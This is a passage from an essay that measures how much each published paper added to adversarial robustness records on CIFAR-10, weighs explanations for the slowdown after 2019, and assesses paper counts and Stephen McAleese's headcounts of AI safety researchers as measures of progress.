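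For medicine, Bloom and colleagues instead counted years of life saved, because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line and not by a steady percentage. Guzey and colleagues object that choosing a unit in which past progress looks steady decides the answer in advance. If output is constant by definition, productivity has to fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

Effort is hard to measure too. When Bloom and colleagues exclude chip companies' research on anything other than semiconductors, the rise in effort shrinks from 18-fold to 8-fold. Guzey and colleagues show that a few more assumptions could remove the rise altogether, for example that half of the remaining research was unrelated to transistor density and that the most gifted engineers had left for software. They present this as a hypothetical and do not believe that the necessary effort stayed constant.

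A narrow measure can also miss progress that has moved elsewhere. A commentary on the blog Nintil compares research to mining, where each mine eventually runs out and people have to open new ones. Bloom and colleagues looked at the whole economy for this reason, but had to rely on total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Guzey and colleagues point out that this measure fell by about 2% in the US between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000.

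Bloom and colleagues replied that ideas have no natural unit and that their claim is about exponential growth. They asked whether anyone believed that the same number of equally able researchers had worked on Moore's Law in 1975 and in 2005. This is a good defense of the claim that productivity fell, but not of the exact factor of 18.

### Papers and records at matching dates

Robust accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep growing by a fixed percentage. The next table therefore shows progress in percentage points and in log-odds, which adjust for the shrinking room for improvement as accuracy approaches 100%. The paper totals come from Carlini, who gave figures for his list in 2019 and 2024, and from Waseda University, which reports 13,697 entries for September 2025. The scores are the RobustBench records for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

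| Period | Papers added | Record at start and end | Points per 1,000 papers | Log-odds per 1,000 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First record to November 2019 | About 1,000 | 44.04% to 59.53% | 15.5 | 0.63 |
| November 2019 to July 2024 | 8,000 to 9,000 | 59.53% to 73.71% | 1.6 to 1.8 | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| July 2024 to September 2025 | 3,700 to 4,700 | 73.71% throughout | 0 | 0 |

After November 2019, the average gain per paper fell about ninefold in percentage points and about eightfold in log-odds. From then until July 2024, the record score rose by 1,418 test photographs out of 10,000, or about one photograph for every six papers.

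Nearly all of the fall in productivity comes from the number of papers. The record rose by 15.5 points in the first period and 14.2 in the second, and the gains in log-odds were almost the same, at 0.63 and 0.65. The calculation does not adjust for the second period being much longer. If the number of papers per year had not grown, productivity would have fallen much less with the same scores.

The total for 2019, Carlini's "1000+", is the least reliable number in the table. A higher total would lower the rate for the first period and raise it for the second, but the two rates would be equal only if the list had at least 4,700 papers by November 2019. That is about half of all the papers Carlini counted by July 2024, which is implausible because the literature was still expanding. Some of the first thousand papers also came out before the first record, so they should not count towards the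 gains that followed it, and excluding them would raise the rate for the first period.

The decline is smaller if we assume a lower maximum score. If the highest realistic robust accuracy is 90%, the rate at which papers closed the remaining gap fell five- to sixfold.

### Allowing for the delay between work and results

A new record may depend on ideas that other researchers published a year earlier, so we can match each record with the number of papers a year before it. Nobody published a total for July 2023, but if the list was growing by about 250 papers a month, it would have held 6,000 to 7,000. The middle period would then have 5,000 to 7,000 papers and a gain of 2.0 to 2.8 points per thousand. The first period would have fewer than 1,000 papers, so its rate would rise above 15.5. Productivity would still fall at least fivefold from the first period to the middle one.

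The zero after July 2024 is much weaker evidence, because calculated productivity was also zero for the two years between the records of March 2021 and ICML 2023. The record then rose by four points.

The leaderboard may have missed a better model, but only a much better one would mean that productivity has held steady since 2024. If each paper had added as many percentage points as in the previous period, the papers added between July 2024 and September 2025 would have raised the record to between 79.5% and 82%. Measuring progress in log-odds instead gives a range of 78.5% to 80%. None of the unlisted defenses described earlier comes close to either range, so productivity has probably fallen again, though not necessarily to zero.

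### Counting only defense papers

If one paper in six proposes a defense, as estimated earlier, about 1,500 of the first 9,000 papers did. The gain between November 2019 and July 2024 was then about 1 point per hundred defense papers, which seems less discouraging than 1.8 points per thousand papers of all kinds.

This does not change the trend if defenses were always one in six papers. But their share may have been higher in the early years, before jailbreaks and other subjects took up so much of the literature. The next table keeps the total at 1,500 defenses and varies how many were among the first thousand papers.

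| Defenses among the first 1,000 papers | Defenses among the next 8,000 | Points per 100 defenses, before and after November 2019 | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 (one in six) | 1,333 | 9.3 and 1.1 | 8.7-fold |
| 333 (one in three) | 1,167 | 4.6 and 1.2 | 3.8-fold |
| 500 (half) | 1,000 | 3.1 and 1.4 | 2.2-fold |
| 783 (78%) | 717 | 2.0 and 2.0 | None |

Defense papers would have stayed equally productive only if 78% of the early papers were defenses, compared with 9% of the later ones. This is unlikely, because the share was about 74% even at machine learning venues, and 40% at computer vision venues. A share of a third to a half among the early papers is more plausible and would mean that productivity fell only two- to fourfold. Much of the ninefold fall in the original calculation may therefore reflect the field's move to other subjects.

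### Counting leaderboard entries

The number of models on the leaderboard is a narrower measure of effort, but the models' developers were almost certainly trying to improve robust accuracy. The table groups the models by the year listed in their RobustBench entries and leaves out the 2018 model that set the first record.

| Year of entry | Models | Rise in the record | Points per model | Log-odds per model |
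|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 18 | 15.49 points | 0.86 | 0.035 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 65 | 7.03 points | 0.11 | 0.005 |
| 2023 and 2024 | 14 | 7.15 points | 0.51 | 0.024 |

Here productivity falls steeply and then, in log-odds, recovers most of the loss. This is because the number of models fell from 25 in 2020 to 4 in 2023 and 10 in 2024, even though the literature was expanding. If the leaderboard is a fair sample, fewer people were competing for the record by 2023, and those who did were unusually successful.

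The models on the leaderboard may not be a fair sample. Researchers decide whether to submit a model, and someone whose method falls 15 points short of the record has little reason to submit it. One paper can also contribute several models. The leaderboard started in 2020, so the models from 2018 and 2019 are ones that somebody thought worth adding later. The recovery casts doubt on a steady decline, but it depends too much on these choices to prove that researchers became more productive.

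The models of 2023 and 2024 also used far more computing power and synthetic data than earlier ones, and Bloom and colleagues' method would count at least the money spent on these as effort. One way to exclude the added computing power and data is to compare only the best scores of a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images. The best score rose by 9.0 points by the end of 2019 and only 5.0 points afterwards. The gain per thousand papers fell roughly fifteenfold, from about 9 points to 0.6. This probably exaggerates the fall, because researchers may have lost interest in training without extra images.

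So the average paper contributed less to robust accuracy after 2019 than before it on nearly every plausible count, but the fall could be anywhere from twofold to fifteenfold. Comparing these figures with the 18-fold fall for computer chips doesn't show which field did better, because the two measure effort differently. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers from spending and wages, whereas a count of papers treats a doctoral student's first preprint the same as two years' work by a large team. Nintil considers whether poorly paid junior academics who contribute little inflate the number of researchers, and concludes that this could be true of the economy as a whole but not of the semiconductor industry. Adversarial machine learning is largely academic, so the objection is harder to dismiss here.

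### What the ratio cannot establish

The average gain per paper is a poor guide to what one more paper would add. Only seven results have raised the record since November 2019, or about one for every 1,200 papers up to July 2024. The average therefore combines a few large gains with thousands of papers that added nothing to the record directly. Funders could not have paid for only the seven successful papers, because nobody knew in advance which ones would succeed.

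The successful papers also relied on other papers, such as the one that introduced the training method TRADES. Papers that break defenses can contribute just as much to the next record, because they stop researchers from building on methods that do not work. The calculation does not credit either kind of paper for these contributions.

We can't observe how the field would have progressed with half as many papers. The record might still be 73.71% if most papers duplicated one another, or only 60% if researchers needed many failed attempts to find the few methods that worked. A low ratio of results to papers is consistent with both possibilities, and also with the problem becoming harder as researchers solved the easier parts.

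Many of the papers were not about improving this score. A paper on poisoned training data adds as much to the denominator as one on a new form of adversarial training, but even solving its problem would not add to the numerator. The ratio for all papers is therefore a fair answer to Carlini's complaint, which also used all papers, but a poor measure of how well researchers working on image robustness did.

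### Progress compared with forecasts

Another way to judge the results is to compare them with what informed people expected, which doesn't require counting papers. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best score any system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The results for 2022 were as follows.

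| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.94 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | +0.45 |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | +0.12 |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | −0.18 |

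Robustness was the only benchmark to fall short. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than AI safety.

The robustness result looks less remarkable when compared with the forecasters' probability distributions. It was towards the low end but inside their 90% credible interval, the range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the answer, so they were not clearly wrong. The video result was similarly far towards the high end of its distribution, while the results for MATH and MMLU were outside their intervals. Hypermind's software sometimes prevented people from entering distributions as wide as they wanted, so the forecasters' real uncertainty about robustness was, if anything, larger.

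The forecasters had expected the record to rise by 3.8 points, from 66.56% when they made their predictions to 70.4% at the deadline, but it did not move. They had foreseen a slowdown but underestimated it. Their forecast implied a rise of a little over 4 points a year, which was less than half the average pace before October 2020 but twice the average pace since then. A listed model first exceeded 70.4% at ICML 2023, about a year after the deadline.

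Record scores rise in occasional jumps, so the choice of deadline matters a great deal. According to *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), a single system, Minerva, raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%, and its developers published that result on the day of the deadline. If they had waited one more day, MATH would have fallen short of its forecast by more than 5 points, a larger shortfall than robustness had, and mathematics would have seemed to be lagging too.

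If the forecasters' errors had nothing to do with whether a benchmark measured safety, robustness would still have a one in four chance of being the benchmark that did worst compared with its forecast. Even if the theory that safety research always lags made this result certain, the result would be only four times as likely under that theory as under chance, so it is weak evidence for the theory.

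MATH also had more room for quick gains than CIFAR-10 robustness. The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest began, and few people had tried to improve it. Researchers had already competed intensely on CIFAR-10 robustness for several years. A fairer comparison would use a capability benchmark of about the same age and difficulty, such as the video test, whose result was only 2.3 points from its forecast.

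Later rounds showed that the errors came partly from the forecasters themselves. For June 2023, the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Hypermind forecasts from the summer of 2022 covered the MATH result but again put MMLU far too low, with a median of 72.5% in July 2022. Steinhardt did about as well as Metaculus, a public forecasting site, and both did better than the Hypermind forecasters, whom he ranked last. A result that exceeds Hypermind's forecast therefore may not have surprised people who know the subject well.

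Steinhardt's 2023 review evaluated only the forecasts for MATH and MMLU. According to the leaderboard, the answer to the robustness question was 73.71% for both June 2024 and June 2025. Checking the contest's forecasts against these figures would test them better than the 2022 result alone. However, the yearly results would not be independent, because a record stays in place until someone beats it, and one slow year makes every later forecast harder to reach.

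## Explaining the gap between papers and robustness

After 2019, the average paper on adversarial machine learning contributed less to robust accuracy than before. There are four main explanations. Robust learning may be very hard. Researchers may have gained more from impressive claims than from careful tests. Most of the papers may have had other aims. Or good ideas may take longer to catch on because there are so many papers. More than one of these can be true, but they lead to different conclusions about whether more papers would help.

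### How much data robust learning needs

A network can learn to withstand attacks on its training photographs and still fail on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Their network classified all the training photographs correctly, even under attack, but its accuracy on the test photographs was about 87% without an attack and only 47% with one. They suspected that the dataset was too small.

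To find out whether a shortage of data could cause this, they analysed artificial data with two classes. Each example consists of $d$ numbers, scattered in a bell curve around the average for its class. They chose the amount of scatter so that a single training example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error. Unless the budget is very small, the number of examples $n$ needed for a robust classifier satisfies

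$$\frac{c}{\log d} \;\le\; \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}} \;\le\; c'$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget and $c$ and $c'$ are constants. The requirement therefore grows roughly with $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 photograph with its 3,072 pixel values. The lower limit applies to every possible training method, so a cleverer algorithm could not avoid it.

However, the result depends heavily on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed examples made up only of the values +1 and −1, and found that a classifier that rounds every number before using it needs no extra examples to become robust. Handwritten digits are mostly pure black or white, which may explain why robust accuracy on them reached about 90% so early. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) also reports that the amount of extra data needed depends on how the data is distributed.

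The amount of training data required can grow much faster than $\sqrt{d}$. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed examples with many large features and one tiny feature whose sign always gives the right label. An ordinary classifier can label every example correctly using only the tiny feature. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn how the large features determine the label. In this construction, each combination of large features has an arbitrary label, which can't be inferred if the combination is missing from the training data. A perfectly robust classifier exists, but the number of examples needed to learn it grows exponentially with the number of features.

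Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same problem in CIFAR-10, a dataset of real photographs. They removed the 512 directions in which the photographs vary most, which left only about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% accuracy, using details that a small perturbation could overwrite. They also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, and each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points of certified robust accuracy. Increasing only the computing power helped much less.

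Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* that robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, apart from a constant factor, when each is measured on its own worst case. This is compatible with the earlier results because Schmidt and colleagues chose data on which ordinary learning is unusually easy. On the hardest data, ordinary learning already needs as many examples as robust learning does.

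The theorem also gives little practical help so far. Its method trains a robust classifier on every possible subset of the training data and combines their predictions by vote, which is impossible for the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. The number of examples it requires depends on how many different labellings the classifiers can produce, and a large neural network can require far more than CIFAR-10 contains. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave it to future work to turn the idea into a better form of adversarial training.

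Part of the difficulty comes from requiring a model to withstand every permitted change to its input. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows that a model needs no more training examples than an ordinary one if it only has to withstand most of these changes, but an attacker will look for the ones it doesn't withstand.

A shortage of data would explain the leaderboard's history well. Record scores have depended on extra or synthetic images, and progress without them has been slow since 2020.

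### Whether robustness costs ordinary accuracy

Some researchers have suggested that a model cannot be both robust and highly accurate. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for another kind of artificial data. One feature matches the label 95% of the time, and an attacker cannot change it enough to matter. Many other features are each only slightly related to the label, but their average predicts it almost perfectly. An attacker can shift all of these weak features a little, so that their average points to the wrong answer. If a classifier's ordinary error is at most $\delta$, then

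$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

where $p$ is how often the strong feature is right. With $p = 0.95$, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy. Unlike a shortage of data, this limit would remain even with infinitely many examples.

But a classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% right with or without an attack. The theorem could therefore help explain why robust models make more mistakes on unaltered photographs, but it does not explain why the best of them get only 73.71% right under attack. The record models have also improved on both measures, although they used more data.

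Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that image datasets do not force this trade-off. They measured the largest difference in any pixel value between each CIFAR-10 training photograph and the most similar one with a different label. The smallest result was 0.212 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly seven times the 0.031 by which an attacker is usually allowed to change each pixel. An attacker within that limit therefore cannot turn one of these photographs into another from a different class. Yang and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier always exists for data separated in this way, and they blamed current training methods for not finding it.

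Yang and colleagues measured distances between photographs in the dataset, which doesn't include every photograph a classifier might encounter. Those distances also don't show how an altered photograph will look to a person. In a test by Bartoldson and colleagues, people disagreed with the label "horse" for a photograph altered within the budget. The perfect classifier Yang and colleagues describe could exist, but it would have to keep calling that photograph a horse, so people would not agree with all its answers.

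Mathematicians are still working on this question. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, showed that if a classifier can take any shape, making it robust moves the boundary between two classes only slightly. The movement is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ when the ideal boundary is smooth, and to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ when it has corners. However, their guarantee for finite data requires up to $1/\varepsilon^{3d}$ examples, a number with thousands of digits for CIFAR-10. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) does find a trade-off under its own assumptions, where accepting more ordinary error in some cases reduces the harm from attacks.

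Theory gives good reasons to expect slow progress, mainly because of the amount of data required, but it does not prove that the present record is close to a limit.

### Rewards for claims that fail

In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Leo Schwinn and his co-authors argue that the gap arose because researchers concentrated on raising benchmark numbers and paid too little attention to sound testing. This produced many improvised defenses that worked only because they made attacks harder to run. When those defenses failed, later researchers had little to build on. By their count, adaptive attacks defeated more than 50 defenses from leading venues, often with methods that already existed when the defense came out.

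Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt described similar problems across machine learning in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018). One was failing to identify the source of an improvement, such as crediting a new network design when better tuning was responsible. They suggested the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers and rewards for short-term success as possible causes. In robustness research, tuning the training settings alone has produced large gains.

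If poor testing were the main obstacle, progress should have sped up once testing improved. By 2020, nearly all researchers were trying adaptive attacks on their own defenses, and AutoAttack and RobustBench had made overstated claims much easier to expose, but the record has risen more slowly since then. This evidence is not conclusive, because the easiest gains may have come first and many tests were still weak after 2020. But it suggests bad incentives explain the wasted papers better than they explain the slow rise in the record.

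Competition for a high score has also produced useful methods. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced the TRADES training method used in most later records. An entry based on TRADES won a public contest with about 2,000 submissions. On average, attackers had to change images 11.41% more to fool the winner than to fool the runner-up.

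### Papers with other aims

Only about one paper in six proposes a defense, so most of the literature could not have raised the record directly. Carlini argued in *Making and Measuring Progress in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), five years before his warning in Vienna, that researchers should measure progress "by how much we learn", not by how much robustness they gain.

By that standard, even failed defenses had some value. Carlini listed a lesson from each of several groups of broken defenses published between 2016 and 2018. For example, he wrote that a model can hide its gradients and that the quantity an attack tries to maximise matters. For 2019 he wrote only question marks. He thought the field had learned a lot, but less than he had hoped.

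Several results have been useful outside the leaderboard:

- **Clearer explanations of what a model uses.** Tsipras and colleagues calculated which pixels most affected a network's answer. In robust networks, these pixels matched the parts of the picture that people find important much better than in ordinary ones.
- **Better starting points for other tasks.** Hanneke and Shaeiri cite research in which robust networks adapted better to new tasks and helped with a range of problems in computer vision.
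- **Better accuracy with little data.** Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits when there were few training examples. The benefit disappeared as the training set grew.
- **Weaknesses in real products.** Schwinn and colleagues point to attacks on commercial programs that identify images by a short code, and on tools that artists use to stop AI systems from imitating their work.

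These results are good evidence against the claim that the field is useless, but they do not explain why defense papers became less productive. Even after allowing for a plausible change in the mix of papers, the gain per defense paper fell about two- to fourfold, so the change in mix explains much of the gap but not all.

### Whether there are too many papers

More papers might even slow a field down. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, suggest two ways this could happen. Readers and reviewers with too much to read may judge each new paper by how it relates to famous ones, which discourages unfamiliar ideas. When many new ideas appear at once, they also compete for attention, so none gradually spreads through the whole field.

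Chu and Evans tested this on about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations from 1960 to 2014, across 241 Web of Science subjects. They compared citation patterns in years when a subject had few new papers with those in years when it had many.

| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 10,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's (1 = identical) | 0.25 | – | 0.74 |
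| Share of new papers that are disruptive | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Typical time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | – | under 1 year |
| Share of citations going to the top 1% of papers, electrical engineering only | – | 8.6% | 16.7% |
| Share going to the bottom half, electrical engineering only | – | 43.7% | just over 20% |

A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. Few papers in large fields succeed, so the times in the third row are good news for only a few new papers. Those few become famous almost at once, which suggests that good papers rarely gain attention gradually.

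These are correlations, and Chu and Evans say they cannot rule out other causes. Fields usually grow as they age, so an old field might have a fixed set of famous papers because of its age rather than its size. Very fruitful early papers might also have caused the growth by attracting more researchers. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* therefore compares each subject with itself over time and adjusts for the calendar year. In this analysis, a tenfold increase in papers was associated with a rise of 0.09 in the similarity of the rankings, about the same as 15 years of ageing. Two tenfold increases would account for 0.18 of the 0.49 difference in the table, or a little over a third.

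Citations are also an imperfect measure of progress. Chu and Evans note that the same 1976 paper has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, though few people would call the field stagnant.

Adversarial machine learning now produces almost 3,000 papers a year, which is near the small end of the table. But its researchers also have to keep up with the rest of machine learning, so the relevant field may be much larger.

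Some signs suggest that researchers rely on a fixed set of favourite methods. The 2024 record model still used the TRADES training loss from 2019 and a standard WideResNet. Bartoldson and colleagues chose that network because it was widely used, even though the previous record had come from modifying its design. But researchers may keep using these methods simply because they work.

Successful ideas seem to have gained attention quickly. Schmidt and colleagues reported in April 2018 that robust learning may need more data, and a model trained with extra images set the record at ICML 2019. The model that set the record at ICML 2023 used an image generator from only the year before, when the field was already large. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post, gives a possible reason. It treats Chu and Evans's theory as plausible but argues that new tools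 can still spread quickly if a small laboratory can easily check that they work, as happened with deep learning. A leaderboard makes such checks easier. Of the four explanations, crowding has the weakest evidence in this field, although nobody can see the good ideas that never caught on.

### Whether more papers would help

| Main reason for the gap | Effect of more papers like the present ones | What would help more |
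|---|---|---|
| The problem needs a new training method | Some progress, at a low rate | More attempts at new methods |
| Robust learning needs more data, or the test has a low maximum score | Little progress | Better training images, or attacks limited to pictures that still match their labels |
| Incentives reward untested claims | More defenses that fail | Independent tests and credit for doing them |
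| Most papers have other aims | No direct effect on the score | Judging those papers by their own aims |
| Too many papers compete for attention | Slower uptake of good ideas | Fewer papers, or better selection |

Only the explanation in the first row is a clear reason to want more papers, and only papers that propose new defenses. Bartoldson and colleagues support a mixture of the first two rows. They call for more efficient training methods and better network designs, because greater scale alone would be impractical. They also call for attacks that produce only valid images.

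### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A random audit of published defenses would test the incentives explanation directly. If most defenses survived, false claims could not be the main problem. If most failed, auditors would still need to find out how much harm the failures did, since a false claim that everyone ignored wastes only its authors' time. They could count how many later defenses built on the failed ones.

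Certified robustness offers another way to check whether weak testing is the main cause of slow progress, because a stronger attack cannot lower a score backed by a valid proof. If weak testing were the main cause, researchers who work with proofs should have done much better, but Prach and Lampert's results suggest that they have not. They designed a network that reached 93.2% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one training loss, or 61.7% certified robust accuracy with another. The certified figure covers image changes less than a third as large as those allowed in the leaderboard's test of total change. Restrictions that make the proofs possible may explain some of the shortfall, but overstated claims cannot, so these results favour the view that the problem is hard.

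Pressure to publish cannot by itself explain why adversarial machine learning has progressed less than other areas of machine learning. Researchers in those areas publish at many of the same conferences and face similar pressure to report high scores, yet ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 is close to 100%. In his 2019 talk, Carlini compared three years of progress in generating images with six years in adversarial machine learning and found the latter much less impressive.

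Publication incentives might explain the gap in combination with the difficulty of testing. Anyone can check a claim about ordinary accuracy by running the model on the test photographs, but checking a claim about robustness means searching for an attack that nobody has thought of yet. A useful comparison would be a field where false claims are equally hard to detect but progress was fast. Incentives and weak tests would look much less important if there were several such fields. If there were none, it would be hard to separate their effect from the difficulty of the problem.

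To test the crowding explanation, researchers could trace each idea behind a record to its first publication and measure how long it took to be adopted. If the explanation is right, these delays should have lengthened as the number of papers grew. Because there are only nine records, researchers would also need to include ideas that improved robustness without setting a record.

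## Judging what paper counts, headcount and citation data can show

Few research fields have a leaderboard like RobustBench. Elsewhere, funders often count papers or researchers and hope that more of either means more progress. Such a count is a fair sign of progress under four conditions:

1. The people counting use the same definition throughout.
2. The average quality of the papers or researchers stays roughly constant.
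3. Past evidence connects the count to the outcome.
4. Nobody benefits from raising the count itself.

Image robustness research has both a paper count and a benchmark score, so we can check how much someone relying on the count alone would have overestimated progress. If the at least 8,000 papers added between November 2019 and July 2024 had each achieved as much as the earlier ones, the CIFAR-10 record would have risen by at least another 124 percentage points, which is impossible because accuracy cannot exceed 100%. Measuring progress in log-odds keeps the prediction below 100%, but it still gives a robust accuracy above 99%, compared with an actual record of 73.71%.

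That error comes from the second and third conditions, because the quality of the papers and their connection to the score both changed. The first condition failed when a program with its own threshold began selecting papers for Carlini's list. The fourth fails in most academic fields, since universities and funders reward people for publishing. Applying the same filter to every year would fix the inconsistent definition, but it would not change the incentive to publish.

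A paper count can still support a weaker claim, such as that researchers have not ignored a subject. Waseda's list gained 2,806 papers in a year. Even if half of them did not belong there, adversarial examples would still be an active research subject.

### Papers written with AI

Language models can draft text and write the code for experiments, which makes the number of papers a worse measure of how much work went into them. If researchers now write a third more papers in the same working time, the 2,806 papers would represent as much labour as about 2,100 did before. If the tools also make it easier to publish weak results, average quality will fall as the count rises.

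The list shows no surge so far, but the change of filter in September 2025 could hide one. Researchers had also been using language models for some time before then.

A better test would apply the same filter to every year since 2021 and track papers per author. Each author of a five-person paper should get a fifth of the credit, because otherwise growth in team size would look like growth in productivity. If papers per author rose sharply but the number of defenses that survive attack did not, the paper count would have become a less informative measure of progress.

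Language model agents could improve the literature if people used them to check published results. They can already break some published defenses, and if attacks took less work, independent audits would be possible for many more papers.

### Estimates of the number of AI safety researchers

People who try to expand AI safety research rely more on headcount than on papers. The most detailed public estimates come from Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), he defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. The definition excludes subjects such as self-driving car safety.

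McAleese listed the organisations doing such work and estimated how many full-time researchers each had. He used staff pages where he could, then answers from employees, the names on publications and LinkedIn. He repeated the exercise in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The table gives his results in full-time equivalents, with ranges where he gave them. Non-technical work includes governance, policy and advocacy.

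| Year | Technical | Non-technical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 277 (99 to 558) | 86 (41 to 203) | 363 (140 to 761) |
| 2025 | 604 | 500 | about 1,100 |

The ranges for 2022 are sums of the lowest and highest figures for each organisation. The true total could be as low as 99 only if McAleese had overestimated the staff of nearly every organisation, so the ranges are wider than ordinary errors in staff numbers would justify. But they do not account for organisations missing from the list.

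Much of the uncertainty is about whom to count. One reader of the 2022 post argued for about 55 non-technical researchers instead of the 93 in an early version, partly because some of the listed research centres did not focus on AI safety. McAleese removed two organisations and changed several other figures, which brought the total to 86. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimates in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that "only a few thousand" people are working on the most important challenges from AI. This estimate is not limited to researchers, so it may not conflict with McAleese's.

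The technical total more than doubled in three years, and some of that growth is certainly real. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 243 of the 604 people. The other 361 work at organisations that already existed in 2022, and some of them may already have worked there then without McAleese counting them.

McAleese's estimates for earlier years are less reliable. His 2025 post assumes that every organisation has had its current number of safety researchers since it was founded, so it gives Google DeepMind 30 in 2010. One reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that the model's figure was too high. Overestimating the early numbers makes growth look slower, so the true rate may be higher than the 21% a year he reports for technical staff.

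Another reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, presumably because he kept finding people who had long been working on AI safety. If the pattern continued, the current count would be 50% to 100% too low, and the true technical total would be roughly 900 to 1,200. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from the new assumption about staff numbers, which weakens the case for such a large undercount. He accepts, though, that he may have missed many people at large companies who work on safety part of the time.

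### The case for and against counting people

Headcount is a better measure of capacity than of progress. Some projects need a minimum number of people. A random audit of 96 defenses, for example, would take one person about five years, so two people could not finish it quickly. Headcount also shows whether a field is training enough newcomers to replace those who leave.

Data on papers, headcount and citations can also be useful long before there are results to measure. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples in 2013, but the first record on the leaderboard comes from a method published in 2017. Someone who judged the field only by its scores during those four years would have seen almost nothing.

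The main reason for counting AI safety researchers is neglectedness, the idea that an extra person achieves more where few people are already working. McAleese wrote in 2022 that the value of additional work is proportional to how neglected an area is. One way to justify this is to assume that every doubling of effort produces the same amount of progress:

$$P = k\ln R \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \frac{dP}{dR} = \frac{k}{R}$$

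where $P$ is progress, $R$ is the number of researchers and $k$ reflects how easy the problem is. When $R$ doubles, the next researcher adds half as much. By this rule, the value of one more technical safety researcher roughly halved between McAleese's two counts, unless the problems became easier in the meantime.

If we count papers instead of people, the rule fits image robustness better than a constant gain per paper does. Between November 2019 and July 2024, Carlini's list doubled a little over three times, and the record rose by about 4.4 points per doubling. At that rate, the record should have risen another two to three points by September 2025, but it did not rise. Since records come in jumps, one missed prediction does not refute the rule. The data points are also too few to distinguish the rule from other forms of diminishing returns.

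Even if the rule is right, $k$ matters as much as $R$. A subject may have few researchers because it is hopeless, and a headcount can't show whether that is the reason.

McAleese also considered how much more a larger field would publish. He used Lotka's law, according to which the number of people who publish $X$ articles is

$$Y = \frac{C}{X^{n}}$$

where $C$ is the number who publish exactly one. For six months of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, he found that $n = 2.3$ fitted best. With 80 people posting once, the law predicts about 16 posting twice and 6 posting three times. Doubling $C$ doubles the total number of posts, but only because the calculation keeps $n$ the same. It assumes that newcomers will be just as productive as the people already there, which is the second condition for trusting a count.

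McAleese warned that more research jobs would not necessarily speed up progress. He expected extra researchers to help most when a problem can be divided among separate teams, or when a larger field attracts more exceptionally talented people. A headcount cannot show whether either condition holds.

Adversarial machine learning is a reason not to expect too much from numbers alone. By the earlier estimate, the latest year's papers represent at least 1,200 years of full-time work, more than the roughly 1,100 that the whole AI safety workforce could supply in a year by McAleese's figures. Yet no new robustness record appeared that year, although most of the papers had other aims.

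McAleese's headcount depends on where people work as well as what they study. He includes robustness and jailbreaks among technical safety subjects, but he counts people mainly at organisations he considers part of the AI safety field, so he will usually miss an academic who studies the same attacks in an ordinary computer science department.

### How FAR AI used neglectedness

FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, sensibly considered both attention and progress in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It judged that robustness was not neglected, because machine learning researchers had given it significant attention. It rated the problem's tractability, meaning how much progress extra work is likely to bring, as only low to medium because progress had been modest.

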